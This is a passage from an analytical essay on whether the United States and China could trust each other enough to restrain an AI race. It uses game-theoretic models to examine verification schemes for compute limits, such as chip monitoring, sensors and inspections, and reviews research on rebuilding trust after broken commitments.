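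Even so, a government in that position would prefer that nobody built superintelligence. The argument fails if a government expects to win safely and wants what victory would bring. Suppose, on the table's scale, that a safe victory is worth 6 and losing control is worth 0. A government that gives itself an even chance of keeping control will value racing while its rival holds back at 3, which makes the game an assurance game. A government that puts its chances at five in six will value it at 5, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The developers in Harari's account, who trusted their future machines more than their rivals, held beliefs close to the second government's. One such government is enough to spoil an agreement, because the other has no reason to hold back alone.

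Some writers think that governments will race even if the technology frightens them. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, is unsafe, but fear a rival's victory more. This fear explains why a state would race if its rival did, but a state would do that in the assurance game too. The article gives a better reason for racing against a rival that holds back, which is that everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize. But at a 50 per cent risk of disaster, a figure the article uses in an example about an ordinary product, a safe victory would have to be worth more than twice as much as mutual restraint to justify racing.

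AGI also may not give any state a decisive military advantage. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not free any state from the danger of nuclear retaliation. A first strike would have to destroy nearly all of an enemy's weapons, nobody could rehearse it realistically, and the enemy could respond with decoys or other ways of delivering warheads. If Fearon is right, a state that falls behind loses less, so it needs less trust to hold back. But the same argument weakens Katzke and Futerman's case for restraint, since a rival with a secure deterrent has less reason to start a war over a data centre. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders will act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. A government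 that wrongly expects its deterrent to fail may still attack.

### Cooperation without trust

States may also cooperate because they expect to lose something later if they cheat now. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the best-known case for this in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited researchers to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against one another many times. The winner, tit for tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move. Axelrod concluded that even enemies can cooperate without trust if they expect to keep meeting, and he pointed to the informal truces between soldiers in opposing trenches in the First World War.

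The prisoner's dilemma above, in which a state that races against a restrainer gets 5, shows how repetition helps restraint. Suppose that after every round there is a three-in-four chance of another, so the game lasts four rounds on average. If two states each restrain until the other races, and then race in every later round, each will get an average of 4 × 4 = 16. A state that always races against such a partner gets 5 in the first round and an average of 6 over the rest, for a total of 11. Its partner gets 0 in the first round and the same 6 afterwards. Two states that always race average 8 each.

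These totals form an assurance game, because conditional restraint is the better reply to conditional restraint (16 against 11) and racing is the better reply to racing (8 against 6). Jervis pointed out more generally that an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma can be analysed much like a stag hunt. Here, conditional restraint pays if a state puts the chance that its rival is playing the same way above two in seven, or about 29 per cent. Repetition therefore makes a little trust sufficient, whereas in a single round no amount would have been enough. The state needs to trust its rival's strategy rather than its goodwill, but without that trust it will still race.

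For repeated play to work, states must also be able to detect cheating, and the victim must still be able to retaliate. If the chance of another round falls below one in three, racing is the better choice even against a partner who would punish it. That might be true of a race for a decisive advantage, since the loser may be unable to punish the winner. Repetition is a better fit for arrangements such as the regular exchange of safety tests, where either side can stop sharing next month. Even there, Fearon argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the terms of an agreement matter more if it will last a long time, so each side has more reason to hold out for better ones before signing.

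Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) adds institutions to this argument. Keohane argued that self-interested states set them up because standing rules make agreements easier to negotiate, give members information about one another's conduct and link many issues, so that a state that cheats on one can lose out on others. A state that hid a large AI training run from a common body might, for example, lose access to other members' warnings about dangerous models. Keohane assumed that the members already had interests in common. His institutions cannot keep a government in an agreement it no longer wants, as the American exit from the Iran nuclear deal showed.

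In Keohane's theory, states build institutions because they distrust one another. Rathbun (2011), in *Before Hegemony*, argues that they must first have what psychologists call generalised trust, a belief that others are trustworthy on the whole. Unlike trust in Kydd's sense, this does not depend on evidence about a particular rival. If Rathbun is right, creating a new AI body would depend partly on the outlook of the leaders in office at the time.

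Karen Cook, Russell Hardin and Margaret Levi argue in *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005) that societies can function well with little trust. Residents of a small town keep agreements to protect their reputations, business partners rely on courts to enforce contracts, and employers monitor the staff they give responsibility to. Distrust can even help, because it leads people to build safeguards. The founders of the United States, for example, divided the government's powers because they distrusted it.

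Most of these examples depend on a state that can punish both parties, and no authority has that power over the United States and China. *Whom Can We Trust?*, a later volume by the same three scholars, names government as the main source of such institutions in complex societies. It also describes an exception that looks more like international politics. The Maghrebi traders, medieval merchants who did business over long distances, made their own rules for dealing with one another. A trader who cheated risked losing income, status and friends. But the traders shared a written language, and their trade was profitable enough to be worth protecting. The United States and China also have trade to lose, but they have little of the common social life that made exclusion a serious punishment for the traders.

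Part of the disagreement about trust is over what the word means. If China held back from superintelligence only because it feared losing control, an American who counted on that restraint would be trusting China in Kydd's sense but not in Hardin's, which requires that China value the relationship.

### Agreements that interests can sustain

A government can join an agreement with a rival it doesn't trust if it would want to comply even when the rival cheated. For example, a government that worries about malfunctions has good reason not to let AI launch its nuclear weapons, whatever its rival does. A ban on AI-assisted bioweapons can work the same way. But such agreements mostly commit states to what they would have done anyway. Kydd notes in *International Relations Theory* that states with no authority above them can agree only to terms like these or to terms they can enforce by threatening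 punishment.

Joint standards can also rest on self-interest if every member gains by using them. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military AI systems easy to tell apart from civilian ones, for example by using distinct hardware. They expect companies to join because governments might pay more for approved systems and shut other suppliers out of valuable markets. That could work for firms that want the contracts, but a military that gained by disguising its systems as civilian ones would still have a reason to cheat. The states in the cartel would therefore need some trust or some way to check compliance.

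Trust becomes necessary when each side would keep an agreement only if it expected the other to keep it too. An exchange of testing methods needs only a little trust, because it can start small and stop as soon as one side fails to do its part. Under a limit on using AI to build better AI, or a halt to advanced development, a government might not be able to recover if the other broke the agreement, so each would have to be very confident in the other or find a way to limit the damage.

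If either government would rather race even if the other held back, more trust will not help. The two would have to make racing less attractive, for instance through penalties a cheater could not escape or evidence that the technology is more dangerous than that government believed. A government can also change its mind after signing. Jervis points out that even leaders who are fully committed to the status quo cannot bind their successors to it. A state that joins a halt meant to last for decades therefore relies on leaders who have not yet taken office.

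## How far can verification take the place of trust?

Verification can sometimes make restraint worthwhile where more trust cannot, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. A state in that game gets 4 if both hold back, 5 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Suppose the two states agree to hold back and to inspect each other, and that inspectors discover secret racing with probability d. The victim then starts racing as well, so both end up with 2. Cheating on a rival that complies is therefore worth

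5(1 − d) + 2d = 5 − 3d,

which is less than 4 once d exceeds 1/3. Inspectors who catch two cheats in five can deter cheating, even though most cheats would escape them.

A state also has to consider the chance that its rival will cheat. Let p be the probability, in its own judgement, that the rival will comply. Complying is then worth 4p + 2d(1 − p), because inspectors sometimes expose a cheating rival in time, and cheating is worth (5 − 3d)p + 2(1 − p). Complying is the better choice if

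p > 2(1 − d)/(1 + d).

| Chance that inspectors catch a cheat | Confidence a state needs that its rival will comply |
|---|---|
| 40% | 86% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 22% |
| 90% | 11% |

Inspection turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. As inspection then improves, the agreement needs less trust, but it still needs some unless detection is certain.

### What the simple model leaves out

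This model assumes that a state caught cheating loses its whole head start, but a state that had secretly developed a powerful AI for a year might keep much of it. If a caught cheat is left with a payoff of 3.5 instead of 2, inspectors have to catch more than two-thirds of cheats to deter cheating. If it is left with 4, even certain detection is not enough. Inspectors would also have to catch more cheats, about nine in ten, if racing alone were worth 20 because the winner would gain a permanent military advantage.

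The victim may also fail to respond. National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a publication sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The INF Treaty fits this description fairly well, since the United States stayed in it for five years after accusing Russia of a violation. If Washington acted on half of the violations that inspectors found, the inspectors would have to find more than two-thirds of all violations to have the same effect as in the model.

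Inspectors can also make the opposite mistake and accuse a state that has complied. If there is a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm that restarts the race, complying is worth 3.8 instead of 4, and the detection rate has to exceed 40 per cent to deter cheating. A rule that triggers retaliation on weak evidence therefore makes honest states less willing to join.

### When inspection reveals too much

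If inspection works this well, a state that wants an agreement could let in as many inspectors as its rival asks for. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) tries to explain why states seldom do. It models a bargain between a state that might arm and a rival that might inspect it. If inspectors could learn only whether the state was complying, the two would always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Under perfect inspection, arming would set off the same race that would have happened without the deal, so neither side would be worse off for having signed, and both would save the cost of arming while the deal lasted. The rival could also offer concessions on other disputes in return for compliance, which the restrain-or-race example does not allow.

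Inspectors usually learn more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also sees how the base is laid out and defended. Inspection must therefore be open enough to deter the inspected state from cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement.

The restrain-or-race numbers can illustrate this. Suppose the inspecting state could exploit what it learns, and that doing so is worth 2 + 4d, where d is the share of cheats that inspections catch. The value rises with d because more thorough inspection reveals more weaknesses. The state will prefer to keep the agreement, which is worth 4, only if d is below 1/2. Deterrence requires d above 1/3, so inspections that catch between a third and a half of cheats would satisfy both sides. If the secrets are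 more damaging and exploiting them is worth 2 + 8d, the inspecting state keeps the agreement only if d is below 1/4. That is too low for deterrence, so no level of inspection would satisfy both sides.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking evidence comes from Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Most of the obstruction was at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of the security office that concealed the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. He had good reason to fear inspection even with no weapons to hide, but senior American officials took his resistance as a sign of guilt. In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They left armies and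 aircraft unrestricted because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how poorly prepared it was.

These examples cannot prove the theory, since Coe and Vaynman chose them knowing how they had ended. But the three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, so even a partial explanation of them matters. Domestic politics may explain some of what the theory does not. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty caused by leadership transitions or social unrest can make arms control possible.

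The theory also suggests an answer to Trump's complaint that inspectors had no unqualified right to enter Iranian military sites. Access to those sites could have helped the United States choose targets for a future attack, so Iran might have refused any deal that included it. Inspections therefore require trust from both states, because the inspected state could cheat and its rival could misuse what inspectors learn.

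This problem could be severe for AI. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be worse when the restricted activity looks like a civilian one and when other secrets lie close to it. The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, and a data centre may hold a company's most valuable software alongside its users' private data. What inspectors should measure is also unclear. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check independently, but AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour in advance, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Most proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore start with the chips, which inspectors can count.

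### What inspectors of AI would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme for checking activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Each state would declare its large chip clusters and what it used them for. A rival government or a third party would then have to establish that the declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that the declared chips did no other large job, and that the state had no undeclared large clusters. The scheme offers six ways of doing this, called layers.

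| Layer | How it could reveal a violation | Readiness and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of the work they do | Some features exist, but insecure chips might need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use, and secure computers rerun samples of the declared work | Technical problems remain, and measurements are imprecise |
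| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Nearly ready, but a small and loyal group might keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple to start, but staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants and intercept communications | Already in use, but outsiders cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues consider the six layers largely independent, so several weak checks could add up to a strong one. If each layer had a one-in-ten chance of exposing a violation and they failed independently, together they would expose 47 per cent of violations, which is above the one-third threshold in the simple model. But a cheat would choose whichever violation was hardest to detect, so more meters in declared data centres would do little to stop a state that could build a secret one.

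Chips that report on themselves would give the most detailed information, but their security has a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security component made by Intel. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly the number of data-centre chips shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. At the same price, replacing all of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips now thought to exist would cost about $600 billion, although some may be secure enough to keep. Separate sensors avoid this expense because technicians could attach some of them to existing chips, but precise measurement might require one for every chip, which would mean millions of sensors.

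Human sources need less preparation than technical verification. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a secret project of that size would have many potential informants. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce the number of people who know about a violation. Their main findings give no date by which the technical layers of verification would be ready, but they expect that violators could evade these layers until research and infrastructure have advanced substantially.

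Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that international inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. One type of secure processor, which would sit beside an AI chip and check its work, could be ready in less than two years and would fit existing chips. The vast majority of the methods they review would need years of research before they could be used.

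One of the more practical proposals is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. The group could still run a model that answers users' questions in text, but it could not efficiently join thousands of other chips to train a large model. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but would not have to see the company's code.

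Scher and Thiergart remain hopeful despite the long wait for better technology, because inspectors with more physical access can often do the same job. Their hope is reasonable if governments will admit the inspectors. But Coe and Vaynman expect a suspicious state to refuse that access, so the methods that are ready soonest may be the hardest to negotiate.

### A treaty that relies on inspectors

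A full draft treaty shows how much access a strict limit could require. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would set limits on the total number of calculations used to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ calculations, training would be illegal. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times that many.
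- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval, and officials would monitor the training.
- Below 10²², developers would need no permission.

Under the proposed treaty, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Interviews and whistleblowers would help enforce a separate ban on research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. The United States and China would form the initial governing council, and each could conduct its own checks on the other. The coalition would introduce these measures in stages, and the halt could last for decades.

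Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the technology, but their view is compatible with this because the treaty relies on inspectors where devices are not ready. The treaty's sponsors also acknowledge that it would give up beneficial uses of AI and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information, but they think racing to superintelligence is worse.

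The research ban may be harder to verify than the limits on chips, because a few people can develop an algorithm without a large data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to verify such a ban, but warns that this work could also show people how to evade it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that controls built into chips are feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". In an earlier pilot, Britain's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test part of the idea, using security features in chips to run confidential safety evaluations. That experience is useful, but a company that volunteers for a test has far less reason to defeat it than a government hiding a military project.

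### The data centres that nobody declares

All these checks depend on finding the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and concludes that hidden facilities are the weakest point. Inspectors can monitor known chips individually and, as a last resort, cut off a facility's power. New chips are relatively easy to track, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the most advanced machines for printing them. Chips that buyers have already installed are harder to track.

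The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI's public catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the chips, although it was not meant to include smaller sites.

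Satellites can find a facility with 10,000 H100s fairly reliably, because it uses about 10 megawatts of power and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. In one test, image-recognition software identified every data centre above that level and missed all four below it. A facility with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide anything. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state is trying to hide a facility, others cannot rule out a secret one with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

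A secret facility of that size, with 10,000 H100s, could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ calculations in about three days if each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. The limit is deliberately low, so crossing it would not by itself produce superintelligence, but better algorithms would let the same facility achieve more each year. Enforcing the treaty would therefore require informants, sales records and intelligence agencies as well as satellite images, and their combined chance of success is very hard to estimate from public information.

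This is also a problem for the simple model. A government that does not know d cannot tell whether it has passed the threshold, and two governments may estimate d differently. If Washington believed that it would find 80 per cent of secret Chinese projects, it would need only 22 per cent confidence in Chinese compliance to support a treaty. A sceptical Congress that put the figure at 40 per cent would need 86 per cent confidence to support the same treaty.

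### Could either government accept the terms?

The British think tank Chatham House argues that neither the United States nor China can accept an enforceable agreement now. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and has no incentive to constrain them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept terms that give outsiders access to confidential training processes or to model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained system behaves. On this view, serious international rules may have to wait until a crisis makes inaction worse than cooperation.

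Designers of verification schemes have a partial answer to the Chinese concern. Baker and colleagues propose a secure computer that both sides guard. The inspected state would control everything that left the room where it was kept, and the inspecting state would supply the machine and make sure that it worked properly. The computer could test a model for dangerous abilities and release only a pass or a fail. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a simpler check, in which an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not reply in time may be busy with undeclared training, but the auditor learns nothing about what it is computing.

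Inspection has been limited in this way before. The INF Treaty became possible partly because American negotiators devised a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. If similar devices worked for AI, inspectors could detect more violations without learning more secrets, and the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe would ease. China could then accept verification without giving a third party access to its model weights, which Chatham House says China must refuse. But most of these devices have yet to be developed, and inspectors would still learn where the data centres are. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other the locations of their nuclear bases.

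Protecting privacy does not resolve the American half of the objection. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides have to be open to a deal before anyone can seriously consider how to enforce it. But "no incentive" is too strong. American regulation cannot stop a Chinese company from building a system that endangers Americans, but a treaty might, though Washington would probably have to accept limits on its own companies in return. Poor relations would not make a treaty impossible. Arms control has succeeded in tense periods as well as in calmer ones, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. Chatham House's case is therefore strongest as a description of what the two governments want now.

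### The trust that remains

A government that reads a rival's power meters has to trust the people who built and installed them. The problem is worse with chips that report on themselves, because the inspecting state may not trust the company that designed them or the factory that made them. The inspected state, in turn, worries that a sensor might hide a device for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple, published designs that both governments examine, and taking random samples apart. If one sensor in a hundred were rigged, engineers who dismantled 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, provided they could recognise the tampering.

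Some equipment could help enforce an agreement as well as monitor compliance. Designers could make chips that stop working unless they receive regular confirmation that their owner is complying. This would make a secret data centre much less useful, but a rival that controlled the confirmations could shut down a country's AI during a crisis by withholding them. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or notifying the inspecting state of each confirmation without letting it withhold any. The second arrangement would give the rival less power, but would also remove its means of stopping a violation.

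Both sides must trust the inspectors, even if a neutral agency sees everything and reports only whether a state is complying. Coe and Vaynman note that one government may suspect the agency of concealing violations, while the other fears that its rival's spies have joined the staff, as reportedly happened in Iraq. Hosts can reduce the risk of spying by accompanying inspectors everywhere, as they have long done in nuclear inspections. Belfield proposes an international AI agency modelled on the nuclear one, but expects that such institutions could take years or decades to build. The draft treaty would be quicker in this respect because it lets the United States and China conduct their own checks, but each would have to admit the other's inspectors to its most sensitive data centres.

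Finally, each side has to trust the other to stay in the agreement. Most of these checks work only while the host government allows them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that Russia ended that cooperation in 2023 by suspending its part in New START's transparency process. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify how other states should respond to a violation. Under the draft treaty, a government that expelled the inspectors would still have its chips, in facilities on its own territory, and could start using them at once. Its rival would know immediately, an advantage over secret cheating, and could restart its own programme. That may be enough if the two have similar numbers of chips and equally skilled researchers. A state with far fewer chips could fall permanently behind even with perfect warning, so before joining it would need more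 confidence that the other side's future governments would want to stay.

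## Can those who broke trust restore it?

Even with good inspections, a state that joins a strict AI agreement has to trust the other side's leaders to stay in it. Pessimists doubt that leaders with a record of broken commitments can win back this kind of trust. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Certain leaders and companies eroded the trust that AI agreements need.
2. They gained by eroding it, and they still do.
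3. Because of their record, others discount their promises.
4. They will hold power during the years in which governments have to agree on rules for AI.
5. Trust will therefore not recover in time.

Even if the first four claims are true, the conclusion follows only if nobody else can build the trust and the agreement cannot work without that trust. The argument therefore applies mainly to high-stakes agreements, and hardly at all to an agreement to set up a hotline.

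### Who gains from distrust

Some leaders did erode trust, as Trump did by leaving the Iran nuclear deal and Putin by suspending New START. Companies fit the argument less well, because they don't sign treaties. China could doubt that Washington would make an American AI company comply, and so distrust the company even if it had never broken its word.

Whether leaders still gain from distrust depends partly on voters. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that American opinion shifted towards cooperation with China in 2025, largely because of Democrats. Two-thirds of Democrats preferred cooperation to limiting China's influence, up 19 points from a year earlier. Most Americans also opposed higher tariffs, but Republicans still favoured limiting China's rise and reducing trade. A Republican president can therefore please his own party by being hostile to China, though he now has less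 to gain among other voters.

Leaders can also gain directly from breaking a commitment, because the benefit often comes before the harm. A president who leaves a treaty is soon free of its limits. In Schmidt's data on treaty exits, the loss of cooperation peaked in the fourth year, when a successor may already be in office.

### What a gesture is worth

To regain trust, a leader has to do something that changes other people's minds. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, can be used to calculate how much a gesture should change them.

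Suppose an observer gives a rival state a 20 per cent chance of being trustworthy, and the rival then announces that it supports safe AI. Perhaps 90 per cent of trustworthy rivals would make this announcement, but because it is easy to make, so would 60 per cent of untrustworthy ones. Out of 100 such rivals, 18 of the 20 trustworthy ones would make the announcement, and so would 48 of the 80 untrustworthy ones. Only 18 of the 66 rivals that make it are trustworthy, so the observer's trust should rise from 20 to about 27 per cent.

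Now suppose the rival invites foreign inspectors into its largest data centres before anyone else has agreed to do the same. Again 90 per cent of trustworthy rivals would do this, but only 10 per cent of untrustworthy ones, because most of them have something to hide. The observer's trust should then rise to

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69 per cent.

This invitation is a costly signal, which is informative because it would hurt an untrustworthy rival more than a trustworthy one. Risk alone does not make it informative. If the invitation were so risky that only 10 per cent of trustworthy rivals would make it, the same share as untrustworthy ones, the observer would learn nothing from it and trust would stay at 20 per cent.

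The same two gestures have different effects at other levels of initial trust.

| Trust before the gesture | After the cheap gesture | After the costly gesture |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 32% |
| 20% | 27% | 69% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% |

A rival can rarely make up for weak gestures by repeating them, because the repetitions are seldom independent evidence that it can be trusted. If they were independent, six easy gestures would do as much as one that required a real sacrifice. But an untrustworthy government that praised AI safety once will probably do it again, so the sixth speech adds almost nothing to the first.

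A record of broken promises lowers the trust a leader starts with, and it can also make observers doubt that his gestures involve real sacrifice. An observer might suspect that a practised cheat would move his secret project elsewhere before inviting others into the data centres. If the observer therefore expects half of all untrustworthy rivals to issue the invitation, his trust would rise only from 20 to 31 per cent.

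A distrusted leader's actions can therefore help restore trust, although the pessimists are right that others will discount his words. In the example, one well-chosen act more than triples the observer's trust. That may still not be enough. In the earlier assurance game, a state had to be two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back. A 69 per cent chance that the rival is trustworthy barely passes this threshold, and only if a trustworthy rival is certain to hold back. The larger difficulty is that a leader who gains from hostility has little reason to make a gesture that requires sacrifice.

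### Why trust falls faster than it rises

Slovic's much-cited *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) argued that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He had asked college students how different news about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in the people who ran it, and they said bad news would affect it much more than good news. One reason he gave is that events that destroy trust are easier to notice. An accident makes the news, but a year without one usually does not. He thought that social and technological changes were systematically destroying trust, and he did not blame conflicts over risk on public ignorance or irrationality.

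Bayes' rule also helps explain why the asymmetry can be reasonable. Suppose trustworthy rivals break 2 per cent of their promises and untrustworthy rivals break half. A broken promise is then strong evidence that a rival is untrustworthy, but a kept promise is only weak evidence that it is trustworthy, because untrustworthy rivals also keep half of theirs. If an observer is 69 per cent confident that a rival is trustworthy, one broken promise cuts that confidence to 8 per cent, and the rival has to keep five promises in a row to restore it. With one arms control agreement every few years, that could take decades.

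Later surveys partly support Slovic. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and also found that bad news affected trust more than good news. But two surveys about nuclear power and the food supply, reported in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), suggest that people's reactions also depend on how much they already trusted the industry. Established trust may survive some bad news. If distrust is just as persistent, Americans and Chinese who already expect the worst of each other will be slow to notice any improvement.

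All of this research is about people's trust in those who manage hazards in their own country. It also relies on what people said about their trust, which may not match how they would act when something is at stake.

### An experiment on repairing trust

In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) observed what people did with money after a partner had betrayed them. They recruited 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, and told each one to expect several rounds with the same partner. In each round the participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. If the participant passed it on, the money tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to return. The partner was fictitious, and the researchers had decided in advance that it would return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the next five.

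The partner also lied to half of the participants. Before each of the first two rounds, these participants read a handwritten note in which the partner promised to return $12. Before the third round, participants in both halves received an apology, a promise that the partner would return $9 every time from then on, both, or neither, which made eight groups in all. After each round, all participants learned what the partner had chosen to return, even if they had kept their money.

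The lies worked at first, since more of the deceived participants passed their money in the second round, but they did lasting damage. Schweitzer and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the participants' choices. The model implies that, if the partner went on behaving well, participants who had received no messages would eventually pass their money about 89 per cent of the time, compared with about 52 per cent for those who had received the lies but no later promise or apology.

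For participants who had not been lied to, the promise raised the chance of passing in the third round by 58 percentage points. The advantage shrank to 35 points in the fourth round and 15 in the fifth, and the model predicts that it would eventually disappear, because the partner's good behaviour was enough to restore trust without the promise. For participants who had been lied to, the same promise raised the chance of passing in the third round by only about 7 points. The apology made no significant difference to trust, but it included no explanation or offer of repayment, and Schweitzer and colleagues accept that a better one might have helped.

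At the end, participants rated the partner's trustworthiness, honesty, integrity and reliability on a seven-point scale. A partner that had not lied and then kept its promise averaged 4.8, while one that had lied first and then kept the same promise averaged 2.7.

In the experiment, a lying partner would have earned an average of $12.10 a round in the first two rounds, compared with $8.53 for a partner that took the money without lying. Over the next four rounds, the liar would have averaged $3.95 a round, compared with $6.48. Lying would therefore have earned about $7 more in the first two rounds and about $10 less in the next four. A player who could leave after two rounds would have gained by lying, which is roughly the position of a leader whose successor will face the consequences.

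### From students to governments

Schweitzer and colleagues write that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers. That goes beyond what they observed, because participants made only five decisions after the betrayals ended. The gap between deceived and undeceived participants was still about 36 points in the sixth round, but the claim about later rounds is a prediction from their model. Governments have decades to rebuild trust, though the pessimists are concerned with AI and assume a much shorter period.

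In other respects the design made recovery too easy, as the researchers acknowledge. Participants who refused to deal with the partner could still see it behaving well, whereas a state that refuses to deal with a rival usually sees less of what the rival does. After inspections under New START stopped, for example, Russia could not have earned much trust by keeping to the warhead limit. The participants also had no history with the partner, and Schweitzer and colleagues expect a betrayal to do more damage in an established relationship.

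But the fictitious partner had fewer ways to repair trust than a government has. It gave up nothing by sending messages, and it could not compensate participants for the first two rounds. A government can make a sacrifice, such as destroying weapons in front of inspectors. A government judging a rival can also have advisers and intelligence agencies study the rival's conduct over many years, although a large bureaucracy may be slower than a student to change its mind.

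The difference between lying and merely behaving badly probably applies to states too. A government that violates a treaty and denies it resembles the partner that lied, while one that gives notice of its withdrawal resembles the partner that kept the money without saying anything. If the comparison is fair, Russia's alleged violation of the INF Treaty will be harder to repair than the American withdrawal that followed.

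The Iran deal is harder to classify. Obama promised relief from sanctions and apparently meant it, but Trump reimposed them. If the Iranian government sees the United States as one player, that player made a promise and broke it. If it sees the two presidents as separate players, only Trump betrayed it, and a third president might start with a cleaner record.

### Do leaders take their reputations with them?

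In Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith's theory, reputations belong to individual leaders. Other states can refuse to cooperate with a leader who has cheated and resume cooperation when somebody else takes over. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, cite this work for the finding that cooperation often resets after a change of leader. If this is right, trust could recover simply because the people who broke it left office.

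Renshon and colleagues tested how much of a reputation belongs to the leader and how much to the country. In their first experiment, 1,804 American online workers read about a territorial dispute between two unnamed countries. The researchers randomly varied whether one of the countries had stood firm or backed down in earlier disputes, whether the same leader had been in charge then, and whether that leader had almost complete control of foreign policy or very little. Participants then estimated how likely the country was to stand firm this time.

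Past behaviour strongly affected the estimates, which averaged 80 per cent if the country had stood firm before and 35 per cent if it had backed down. For leaders with complete control, this gap was 51 points if the same person was still in power and 28 points under somebody new. A change of leader therefore removed 23 points, or a little under half of the country's reputation. For leaders with little control, a change removed only 16 points.

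The second experiment used a detailed, realistic crisis between the United States and Iran. The leader's own share of the reputation was smaller there, at 11 points for a powerful leader and 5 for a weak one. The average effect of past behaviour was still 34 points, so most of the country's reputation would have survived a change of leader. Real governments know even more about each other than these participants did, so a new leader could reset even less of the reputation. But Renshon and colleagues expect officials to distinguish between leaders and countries more carefully than the public does, so a new leader could instead reset more of it.

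They also point out that reputations attach to the country more when its leaders resemble one another. A successor groomed by Xi or Putin would probably inherit much of his predecessor's reputation, while an American president who replaced one from the other party might inherit less.

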